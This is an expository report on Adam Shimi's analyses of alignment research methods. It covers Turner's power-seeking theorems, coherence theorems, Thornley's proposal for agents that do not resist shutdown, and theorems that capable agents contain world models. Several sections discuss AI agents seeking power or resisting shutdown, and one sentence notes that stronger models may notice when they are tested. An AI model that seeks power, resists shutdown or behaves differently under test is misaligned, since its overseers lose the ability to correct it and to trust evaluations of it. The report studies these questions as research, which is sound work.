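# Adam Shimi's Analyses of Selection Theorems and Safety-Capabilities Tradeoffs

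## What Shimi means by an epistemic strategy

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any in existence, which raises the question of how anyone can learn how such a system will behave before one exists. In October 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who draws heavily on theoretical computer science, published two posts on this question on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and debate. Each post analyses somebody else's argument. One examines John Wentworth's programme in *Selection Theorems*, which aims to prove what kinds of agent a process such as training will produce. The other examines Steve Byrnes's argument that every alignment proposal must trade some capability for safety.

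Both posts apply a method from an essay Shimi published earlier that month, "On Solving Problems Before They Appear: The Weird Epistemologies of Alignment". The essay opens with the task of curing a disease that has not appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or try a drug on a patient. Shimi thinks alignment looks even more hopeless, since the problem is new and the technology that will cause it does not exist yet.

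Shimi describes science as making claims about the world and then checking them. The check can be very indirect. Astronomers cannot see a black hole, so they look for light from the matter falling into it. Engineers build the best thing they can think of, watch how it fails, fix it and try again. Both methods require the thing being studied to exist. Alignment researchers can build toy versions and study present-day systems, but they then need a separate argument that the toy resembles the real case. Shimi adds that with a dangerous enough system, there may be only one attempt.

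Shimi claims only that the methods of science and engineering lose some of their guarantees in alignment. An earlier draft of the essay came close to concluding that they can do nothing for alignment, but he disowns that reading in the published version. These methods are so good that people can normally use them without thinking about how they work, but in alignment people have to think about it. He has two opposite mistakes in mind. Some machine-learning researchers assume an experiment on a current model is relevant to alignment simply because it is an experiment, and some critics dismiss an abstract argument simply because it contains no experiments.

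### Writing a strategy out

Shimi uses "epistemic strategy" to mean the way a piece of research produces knowledge, which he writes out as a list of steps. His example from natural science has four steps: look at the data, find a good explanation, use it to predict something new, and get new data to check the prediction. This strategy is hard to apply to future AI systems because a researcher can carry out the first three steps on present-day systems but has no way to check the prediction on the future ones.

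Programmers call a reusable outline of a solution to a recurring problem a "design pattern." Shimi suggests that if a paper is a program whose output is knowledge, its epistemic strategy is the underlying algorithm or design pattern. A researcher can follow a sound strategy and still reach a wrong conclusion, just as a programmer can follow a good pattern and still write a broken program. The pattern mostly helps people see which parts of the work matter most.

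Shimi expects three benefits from writing strategies out. Newcomers and researchers from other fields can see the purpose of a piece of work without already sharing its approach. Critics can focus on the steps the argument depends on rather than the details of presentation. Over time, the written-out strategies form a library that alignment researchers can draw on when they face a new problem.

Both October posts therefore have the same form. Shimi first reconstructs the steps of the argument, including any that its author left implicit, and then asks how each step could fail. He likens this to falsification, the attempt to refute a scientific model by observation. His method is a weaker test, since an argument can survive every objection anyone has thought of and still be wrong. But it requires a sceptic to name the step that fails, rather than just object that the argument is too abstract.

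### Power-seeking and the simplex method

The essay's best worked example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals help with nearly any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement. An agent that wants to make paperclips and an agent that wants to cure cancer both do better if they stay switched on and acquire resources. Shimi asks what kind of claim this is. A claim about "most goals" is about the space of all possible goals, and nobody has a sample from that space.

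Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, small formal worlds made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number and stands for the agent's goal. A policy is the rule that maps the agent's situation to its actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on reward. The power of a state s is then an average over goals:

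POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent with reward function R can expect from s onwards, γ sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. Suppose rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has power 1/2. If the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, because the higher of two random rewards is larger on average than a single one.

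The theorems rest on counting. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all the ways to shuffle which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent can switch off, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in either of two other states, and these three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Switching off is best in the two where the "off" state gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the states connect, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, then in every orbit at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. In their Pac-Man example, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while other directions keep thousands of possible outcomes open. An agent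 that maximises average reward will therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's own score.

None of this is true by definition. The paper includes a small environment where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal with probability only 1/3.

Shimi compares the result with an old puzzle about the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under linear constraints. Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its slowest input. By that measure the simplex method looks hopeless: since 1972 they have known of inputs on which versions of it take exponentially many steps. In practice it is fast, and all linear-programming software relies on it. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, offered an explanation. Take an input x, add a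 little random noise, and average the running time T over the noise. Then look for the x that makes this average worst:

smoothed complexity = max over x of E[T(x + noise)]

They proved that for the simplex method this quantity grows only polynomially with problem size. A follow-up article with the same short title, *Smoothed analysis of algorithms*, explains that an algorithm with a good smoothed analysis does well on almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood of inputs.

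Shimi pictures the simplex method's running time as the height of a mostly flat landscape with a few very high, thin peaks. A traveller who lands at random, or who aims for a peak and misses slightly, ends up on the flat part. He then uses the same landscape for AI goals, with the peaks standing for goals that give an agent no reason to seek power. An AI designer wants to hit one of these peaks, whereas a user of the simplex method wants to avoid them. The peaks are small targets, and a designer who misses one even slightly ends up with a goal that gives the agent a reason to seek power.

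The picture of rare, steep peaks goes further than the theorems. "At least as many" guarantees only half of an orbit, and in the three-state example a third of the shuffles favour switching off, so the peaks aren't always rare. They do become rarer as the options multiply. With a thousand places to settle and a different reward in each, switching off is best in one shuffle out of every 1,001. The theorems also don't show that the peaks are steep. Spielman and Teng average over *small* changes to an input, whereas an orbit contains every shuffle, however drastic, so the goals without power-seeking could all sit together on a broad plateau and the theorems would still hold. Shimi includes this objection in his own list of ways to attack the argument, and suggests counting only the small shuffles. He also suggests arguing that the way people actually choose goals for AI systems steers towards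 the peaks.

That last suggestion points to the largest gap. Shimi stresses that neither Bostrom nor Turner claims to know how people sample from the space of goals. Turner and colleagues note that they count all shuffles equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others, and they close by saying that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Philosophers have since developed this criticism. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea of convergence on power contains some truth, but that it may predict little about an agent unless one knows something about its goals, and that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that power-seeking theorems, including Turner's, do not establish the convergence claim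 that the argument for AI risk needs. The other half of Shimi's comparison has faced similar criticism. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) lists limitations that it argues undermine smoothed analysis as an explanation of why the simplex method is usually fast.

Turner has also changed his mind about what the theorems show. In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents may fall far short of optimal reward. They replace optimality with a broader condition, roughly that someone can redirect the agent's choices towards different outcomes by changing a parameter such as its goal. Turner has since said that the original paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent aims at. Reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something else. Years earlier, a critic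 had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner now says that the critic was right and that ignoring the point made his work less useful. He still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose plans by their results, such as how many diamonds a plan yields. So the comparison with smoothed analysis holds, at most, as a statement about the space of goals. A forecast about training would also require showing which goals networks learn.

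Two shorter comparisons in the essay move the argument in a similar way. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimise hard for it. Critics object that human values shift, so there is no fixed target to miss. Shimi replies that a moving target is presumably harder to hit than a fixed one, so any difficulty with the fixed one carries over, and the dispute should be about which problem is harder. He also compares Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that high competence is compatible with almost any goal, to the proofs that certain techniques cannot settle P versus NP, a major open question in complexity theory. The thesis blocks arguments that go directly from competence to good values, and it can do so even if it has exceptions.

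### Whether alignment is a special case

In the comments on the essay, an experimental neuroscientist doubted that any of this sets alignment apart. Neuroscientists have brains to probe, but they often do not know which features matter or which experiment to do next. They take their ideas from philosophy, simple models, thought experiments and even a sense of elegance. They also disagree about whether laboratory tasks reveal anything about how the brain works.

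Shimi agreed almost entirely. He answered that many sciences use far more strategies than the textbook cycle of model, prediction and test. He thinks alignment is peculiar in that neither the problem nor the technology exists yet, and in that its possible urgency makes it more important to be clear about method. He compared it to trying to cure a neurological illness with no access to human brains, only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. His concession reduces the essay's contrast between alignment and other sciences to a difference of degree in how researchers find ideas. They differ more in how they check ideas, because evidence from human brains can eventually refute a neuroscientist's bad theory.

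That difference has narrowed since 2021. By late 2026 developers have capable agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and when one misbehaves, researchers can rerun the episode, vary the conditions and try a remedy. All four steps of the natural-science strategy are therefore available for those agents, but the fourth is still missing for their successors. A test shows how one model behaves under the conditions of the test. A stronger model will have had different training, will have more options and may be better at noticing when it is being tested, so anyone who applies the result to it has to argue that the two models are alike in the ways that matter.

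Which strategies are worth using thus depends on the question, and Shimi later defended this as a general view of science. In a post written while he worked at the alignment company Conjecture, he complains that Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and even Paul Feyerabend looked for a few simple rules that would hold in every field, or concluded that there were none. His counterexample, taken from the physicist A. Zee, is that when physicists have to guess an unknown function, they guess a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential, and are usually right. The same guess would be badly wrong for the functions behind advanced machine-learning tasks or social processes. On this account, physicists succeed partly because their problems are easier. Shimi wanted a toolbox that pairs each strategy with the circumstances in which it works, and he thought nobody had yet written one.

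## How selection theorems are proved, applied and broken

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth wants a type signature for agents, to describe what kind of thing an agent is. In programming, a function's type signature states what sort of data goes in and what comes out. The equivalent for agents would have three parts. The *representation* lists an agent's main components, such as its goals and world model, and the mathematical objects that stand for them. The *interfaces* are whatever passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment. The *embedding* relates this abstract description to the underlying physical system, such as neurons or network weights.

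Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, but they disagree about what an outcome is. It may be the result of a bet, a state of the whole world or a history of such states. Wentworth thinks human goals are instead about things in people's own mental models of the world.

He hopes to settle such questions by proving which type signatures evolution or training selects for. He expects the main benefit to be a better understanding of human values. According to earlier work, inferring people's values from their behaviour requires extra assumptions about people, and theorems about evolved agents could supply them. He also wants to know what kinds of agents might arise by accident in training. He expects good enough theorems to get the field most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment.

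### Two hypotheses and a conclusion

Shimi reduces a selection theorem to two hypotheses and one conclusion. The hypotheses are a selection pressure and a class of environments, and the conclusion is a condition that any selected agent must meet. The selection pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or machine-learning training, or a criterion, such as never accepting bets that guarantee a loss. A mechanism always implies a criterion, but a criterion need not come with a mechanism. Training, for example, favours whatever scores well on its loss function.

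*Coherence theorems*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. The traveller starts in San Jose with $100 and pays $1 for each ride to a preferred city. Three rides later the traveller is back in San Jose with $97, and after 33 such rounds has $1 left. This is a *dominated strategy*, because staying in San Jose would have been better in one respect the traveller cares about and worse in none. In this example, the selection criterion is to avoid dominated strategies, the environment is one that offers all three rides, and the conclusion is that a selected agent's preferences are not circular.

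The result also depends on which rides are available. If the only taxi goes from San Jose to San Francisco, a traveller with circular preferences pays $1 to reach a city they prefer, which isn't a loss, so the criterion doesn't exclude those preferences. A broader class of environments therefore makes a theorem easier to prove, because it contains more situations that expose a flaw. It also makes the theorem harder to apply, because someone must show that real agents face all those situations. Shimi advises using the smallest class that still makes the proof work.

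Most of the theorems that Wentworth lists rely on a criterion. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, comes closer to describing a real selection process. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money on heads. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest average wealth, but the chance of having anything left after ten tosses is only 0.6%. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and almost surely makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Wentworth values this result because it describes which bettors end up with the money and doesn't depend on what a bettor ought to want.

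### The dispute over coherence theorems

The theorems that existed in 2021 gave behavioural constraints. Shimi observes that people tended to prove them backwards, starting with a kind of behaviour and looking for a criterion that only agents with that behaviour meet. He thinks such theorems are still useful, but they identify a criterion that selects for the behaviour, not what a given process will select. He also warns that a theorist can slip the desired conclusion into the criterion.

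Alignment researchers have often claimed that coherence theorems, the best-known family of selection theorems, show that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must act as if it maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the cited results and argued that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility maximisation from four axioms about preferences and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already transitive and complete.

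Completeness means that, between any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is exactly indifferent would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. Many people would still have no preference, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone with this gap could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy never makes it act against its preferences and prevents all such losses.

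In Shimi's scheme, the objection breaks the proof at the step from criterion to conclusion. The proofs assume completeness, which is already part of what it means to maximise expected utility. Using a broader class of environments doesn't fix this, because the policy works whatever trades the agent is offered. The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and Wentworth had already identified the absence of internal memory as a hidden assumption of coherence theorems.

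One commenter answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps that returns it to its starting point makes it pay money overall. Then its preferences cannot be cyclic, because cyclic preferences would make it lose money on such a series. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every swap also assumes from the start that its preferences are complete.

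The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* to train agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they stay useful but do not resist being switched off. The plan may not work if capable agents tend to complete their preferences.

Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell argued that such preferences tend to become complete. Their model is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If the only route from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, they are stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

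John and David can solve this with a contract. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They use random numbers to decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The net effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. With the utilities in the example, each ten percentage points of probability shifted from mushroom to pepperoni adds 0.1 to each man's expected utility. Once they have given up both vetoes, the committee has complete preferences.

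Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. An agent that foresees the pepperoni offer can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni and get the same benefit without completing its preferences. An agent that cannot foresee the offer never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell concede that it is odd for their committee to plan ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest that a designer or a training process might do the planning instead.

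Thornley allows that training might have this effect, but says that completing an agent's preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose half the time choosing A means missing an improved A, and half the time choosing B means missing an improved B. The agent then misses an improvement half the time, whatever it commits to.

I think the reply therefore holds only as the claim that training on the right mix of tasks could push agents towards complete preferences. Whether it does depends on the tasks and the training method. Avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself guarantee complete preferences.

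Wentworth and Lorell later proved a coherence theorem that doesn't involve trades. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), an agent moves between states and only the final state has value. If every state is always within reach, a policy of staying put can be optimal only when all final states are equally good. The restriction to final states is essential, because with rewards at every step, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. The theorem also defines preferences only by patterns of choice, so someone who sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album counts as indifferent. An agent with preferential gaps can count as incoherent under this definition without losing anything by its own standards.

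### Arguing for internal structure

Even a sound theorem about an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its internal structure. A traveller who never wastes a fare might be comparing the value of each city or following a printed list of directions. Wentworth wants structural constraints, for example that an agent has a separate world model with known connections to its other parts. Shimi thinks such results would restore some of the guarantees that science and engineering lose in alignment. Researchers would still lack the technology, but they would know something about how it works and could predict more precisely how it might fail.

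Shimi expects structural theorems to start from mechanisms, since the aim is to learn what training or evolution produces. He also expects them to be probabilistic, because any mechanism can find some ad hoc agent that performs well without the structure. A theorem can therefore cover most of the agents that the mechanism favours, but not all. He lists four ways to argue for such a conclusion and a way to break each argument.

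| Argument for the structure | How to break it |
|---|---|
| The mechanism finds agents with the structure more easily. | Show that it also easily finds many agents without it. |
| Most of the selected-for agents have the structure. | Show that they are not a majority. |
| Agents with the structure are easier to sample. | Show that the theorem considers the wrong set of agents, and that in the right set agents without the structure are easier to sample. |
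| A proposed sampling method yields the structure with high probability. | Show that real selection gives agents different probabilities, or reaches agents that the method cannot. |

Even if most well-performing agents have a property, training may usually produce agents without it. Suppose 90 of 100 well-performing agents contain a world model, but training is fifty times as likely to reach each of the other ten as each of the 90. About 85% of trained agents will then lack a world model. Turner's theorems have the same gap, since they concern the number of goals and don't establish which ones training instils. Shimi expects researchers to combine several of these arguments.

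Wentworth's favourite way to prove a selection theorem is to show that training finds certain agents more easily. He focuses on *broad* optima, which are good designs that stay good when their parameters change a little, because gradual search is unlikely to reach a design whose neighbours all perform badly. He conjectures that broad optima tend to be modular, or made of parts with few connections between them, so that a change inside one part leaves the rest working.

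Wentworth also offered a calculation for a loss with two parameters, where a and b are the second derivatives at the minimum and c is the interaction between the parameters. He took a large value of ab − c² as the sign of a broad optimum, which would favour designs with no interaction. A commenter pointed out that this seemed backwards. The area in which the loss stays below a given level is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²), so with a = b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.9 makes the area about 2.3 times larger. Wentworth conceded that he had plausibly made a sign error, and another commenter suggested repairing the calculation by holding different quantities fixed. This does not refute the informal argument for modularity, but the calculation as it stands does not support it.

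Another commenter, writing under Shimi's post, noticed that many of his ways to break a theorem are potential experiments. Researchers can train many networks, look for the structure inside them and compare the results with the theorem. Structural theorems would therefore allow much more empirical work on alignment. Progress was slow at first, and a reader who returned to *Selection Theorems* a couple of years later had seen little research of this kind.

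### Applying a theorem to a real system

Anyone who applies a selection theorem first has to check that the selection exists. If the theorem assumes a mechanism, they have to check that real selection works as the theorem describes, and a critic can look for differences that greatly change the outcome. If it assumes a criterion, they have to explain why anything would enforce it. In the taxi case, drivers who are happy to keep taking the fares might enforce it, or a developer might train the waste away.

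Coherence theorems also need an environment with situations that can be described as bets, something that works like money, and enough variety that every flaw makes the agent lose something. Wentworth thinks they apply most easily to financial markets and fail for humans mainly because of their hidden assumptions.

The last step is to work out what the conclusion means for the real system. Shimi believes most applications go wrong here, and he leaves the step as an open problem because he has no strategy for it. With coherence theorems, the question is whether an agent *can be modelled* as maximising a utility function or *contains* one that it consults. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people treat the first claim, which is hard to dispute, as if it established the second, which is frightening and needs its own argument.

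World models raise the same difficulty. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that good control requires making a model. Their setting has a system S, a regulator R that sees S and acts, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For example, S could be the weather, R a heating controller and Z the temperature of a room. They call a regulator good if it minimises the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable Z is, and does not randomise needlessly.

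The proof of the Good Regulator Theorem shows that a good regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, S. If the regulator randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcome by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. In an example from *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a regulator that randomises in one of three equally likely states produces one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always chose the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would be zero.

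But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also follows a fixed function. A commenter on Wentworth's analysis of the theorem imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless someone cleans them, which works only sometimes. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as good, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the city.

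Wentworth repairs the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) with a result known as the Gooder Regulator theorem. He replaces low entropy with high expected utility and gives the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator first sees some data X and stores a summary M. It then sees further data Y, which determines what problem it faces, and chooses an action using M and Y. The summary must be as small as possible while still allowing the best decision every time. The problems must also be varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best action differs in at least one problem.

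Suppose one forecast implies a 70% chance of rain and another implies 60%. For some value of Y, the choice might be whether to buy a 65-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The ticket is worth buying only after the first forecast, so M has to distinguish the two. Forecasts that imply the same chance of rain lead to the same best decisions, so the smallest M does not distinguish them. M therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities that X implies for S, written P(S | X), and a regulator that ignores its data no longer qualifies.

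Wentworth describes the result as showing that the system contains an explicit world model, whereas Shimi lists it among the behavioural theorems, as a result about what an agent must be able to remember. I think Shimi's label is closer to what the proof shows. The proof establishes what information M holds, but it assumes that the regulator has a separate store M, and it allows any encoding of the probabilities, however scrambled. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same distinction for the original theorem and for Wentworth's intermediate versions, which constrain only how inputs relate to outputs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life has many examples of systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model.

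Wentworth expects the Gooder Regulator theorem to apply to most neural networks in practical use. Someone would first have to decide which parts of a network count as the regulator, its inputs and its summary M, and he notes the answer will vary by architecture.

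## Recent theorems on world models, checked against Shimi's steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) look only at an agent's policy, so they don't need to divide a network into such parts. They prove that an observer who can give a capable agent enough different goals can work out from the agent's choices how its environment behaves. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the idea to more realistic agents, cites Wentworth and calls the results selection theorems. Neither work appears to discuss Shimi's post, so the comparison with his steps and the verdicts drawn from it are this report's own.

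### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability P of moving to any given next state. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities.

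The agent receives goals made of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal may offer alternative sequences of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n.

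The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time and a robot has to pull it ten times. The robot can aim for at most r openings or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. With r = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 65%, so an optimal robot chooses that. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so the robot switches. An observer who knows nothing about the lever can infer from where the robot switches that the lever works about 70% of the time. A suboptimal robot with a failure rate of 0.3 must still switch at the same point, because the wrong choice would succeed too rarely.

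Repeating this for every transition gives the observer a complete model. If P̂ is the estimate, its error is bounded by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51, which allows 25 trials, the bound is about 0.105, so the estimate lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.021, twice the probability, so the theorem does not require the agent to represent the transition as possible. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that probability would require goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

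Agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. A robot whose goal is to open a hatch with its next action only needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether their chances are 70% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tried the procedure on agents that violate the theorem's assumption. They trained agents on records of random moves in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using longer records to make the agents more competent. For each record length, they retrained the agents ten times on different records. Every agent failed some goals completely, which makes the theoretical bound useless. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n was the greatest goal depth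 at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04, so halving the error takes goals about four times as deep.

### Average regret and hidden states

Nayebi gives a theoretical reason why such agents can still reveal a model. Each either-or goal is a bet. Suppose one side wins 80% of the time, a margin of 0.3 over even odds. An agent that puts probability w on the wrong side wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time, so it loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. For a margin m, the general formula is

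regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

A regret of 0.03 at a margin of 0.3 therefore means the agent puts 4% probability on the wrong bet. At a margin of 0.01, the same regret would allow it to bet wrongly three times in four. We can infer an agent's predictions from low regret only when the outcome's probability is far enough from 50%.

Since the formula applies to each bet separately, Nayebi can average it over many bets. The resulting bound still holds if an agent fails some goals completely or randomises (which Richens and colleagues rule out), but it is looser. With an average regret of 0.03, one version limits the average error to about 2/√n + 0.04 for n trials, or 0.24 for a hundred trials.

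Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the full state of their environment. The agent bets on what it would observe after a given series of actions, based on what it has seen so far. Low average regret again means that it rarely makes the wrong bet when the odds are clear. But these bets alone don't reveal the underlying probabilities, because an agent makes the same choice at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and repeats the offer with different odds. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.15.

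The memory result follows from the same reasoning. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a bet has an 80% chance of winning after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way after both. However it divides its bets, its average regret over the pair is 0.375. An agent with much lower regret must therefore remember which history it has been through, at least in most such cases.

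*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that act instead of betting. If two hidden versions of an environment require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in that state. This alone does not give the agent a world model, so the paper also assumes that its memory is good enough to predict the value of actions for a set of goals that test what happens next.

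### How close the criterion is to the conclusion

Shimi warned that a theorist can slip the desired conclusion into the selection criterion, and in these theorems the criterion is close to the conclusion. The task of aiming for at most seven openings in ten pulls amounts to a question about a probability, so an agent that is good at enough such tasks will naturally hold information about the probabilities.

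*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that may not be able to see the state, including agents to which every state looks the same. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one deliberate choice at the start and then moves at random until it has completed the trials. It needs to know the probabilities because the goals refer to the true states, and it can achieve a goal without ever finding out.

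Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and says it depends on two features of the setting. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. The theorem also includes no penalty for slowness, and adding one might make it false.

Some of the original proof's demands on the agent are unnecessary. That proof uses goals that allow a huge number of sequences of hits and misses, but Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time. Suppose an optimal agent would rather try for three misses in a row than one hit, but would rather try for one hit than four misses in a row. The chance of a hit must then lie between 0.276 and 0.318. If the agent can randomise, Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one-half, because an agent with a higher rate could flip a coin at every choice and reveal nothing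 about the chance of a hit.

A more ordinary goal requires much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a policy that is optimal for a single reward function and an observer who starts with no information about the environment. The number of bits the observer gains by learning the policy is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Perfect performance on one goal therefore leaves most of the environment undetermined. The stronger theorems depend on competence across a wide range of goals.

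Nayebi accepts this limit and writes that no such theorem can force an agent to make distinctions its goals never test. The theorems about hidden states also exclude sets of bets where one side is almost always right, because an agent that always chose that side would do well while knowing nothing, like the idle regulator in the city.

### Whether real agents meet the conditions

Shimi next asks what would enforce the criterion. Training enforces good performance on the tasks it includes, and Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent could acquire a world model by training on many tasks. Their proof needs only a small subset of the goals in the theorem, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would work too. But nobody has shown that the tasks developers train AI systems on form such a set. The theorems establish what follows if training succeeds on the right tasks, and how often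 it does remains an open question.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that realistic agents are not equally competent everywhere. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions based only on the current state and goal. If such an agent is not optimal, for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse. A small weakness is enough because it compounds. If an agent's choice at one step works 90% as often as the best choice, and a goal requires that step 22 times in a row, the agent's success rate falls below a tenth of the best possible rate.

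This weakens one consequence that Richens and colleagues draw from their theorem, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. For the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. This doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which applies to any fixed depth. Nayebi avoids the problem by using averages, but an average over transitions can hide a large error in the one transition that matters.

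Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who saw only the behaviour and assumed the agent was competent could recover that false model. To avoid this, they propose testing one transition at a time and accepting the estimate only where the agent passes. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is about 0.043 instead of 0.105. The test, however, needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to learn about an unknown one.

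They demonstrated the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. It often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. They had given the agent an incomplete model of the maze to plan with, so the demonstration shows that the test can find the accurate parts of a model but provides no evidence that training produces a model.

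Richens had by then also co-written *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the problem that a full model of the world requires immense detail. It proves that agents which achieve aims stated in language must have a partial model, covering the states and actions relevant to those aims. This is weaker than proving that they must have a complete model, but it is easier to believe of a real system.

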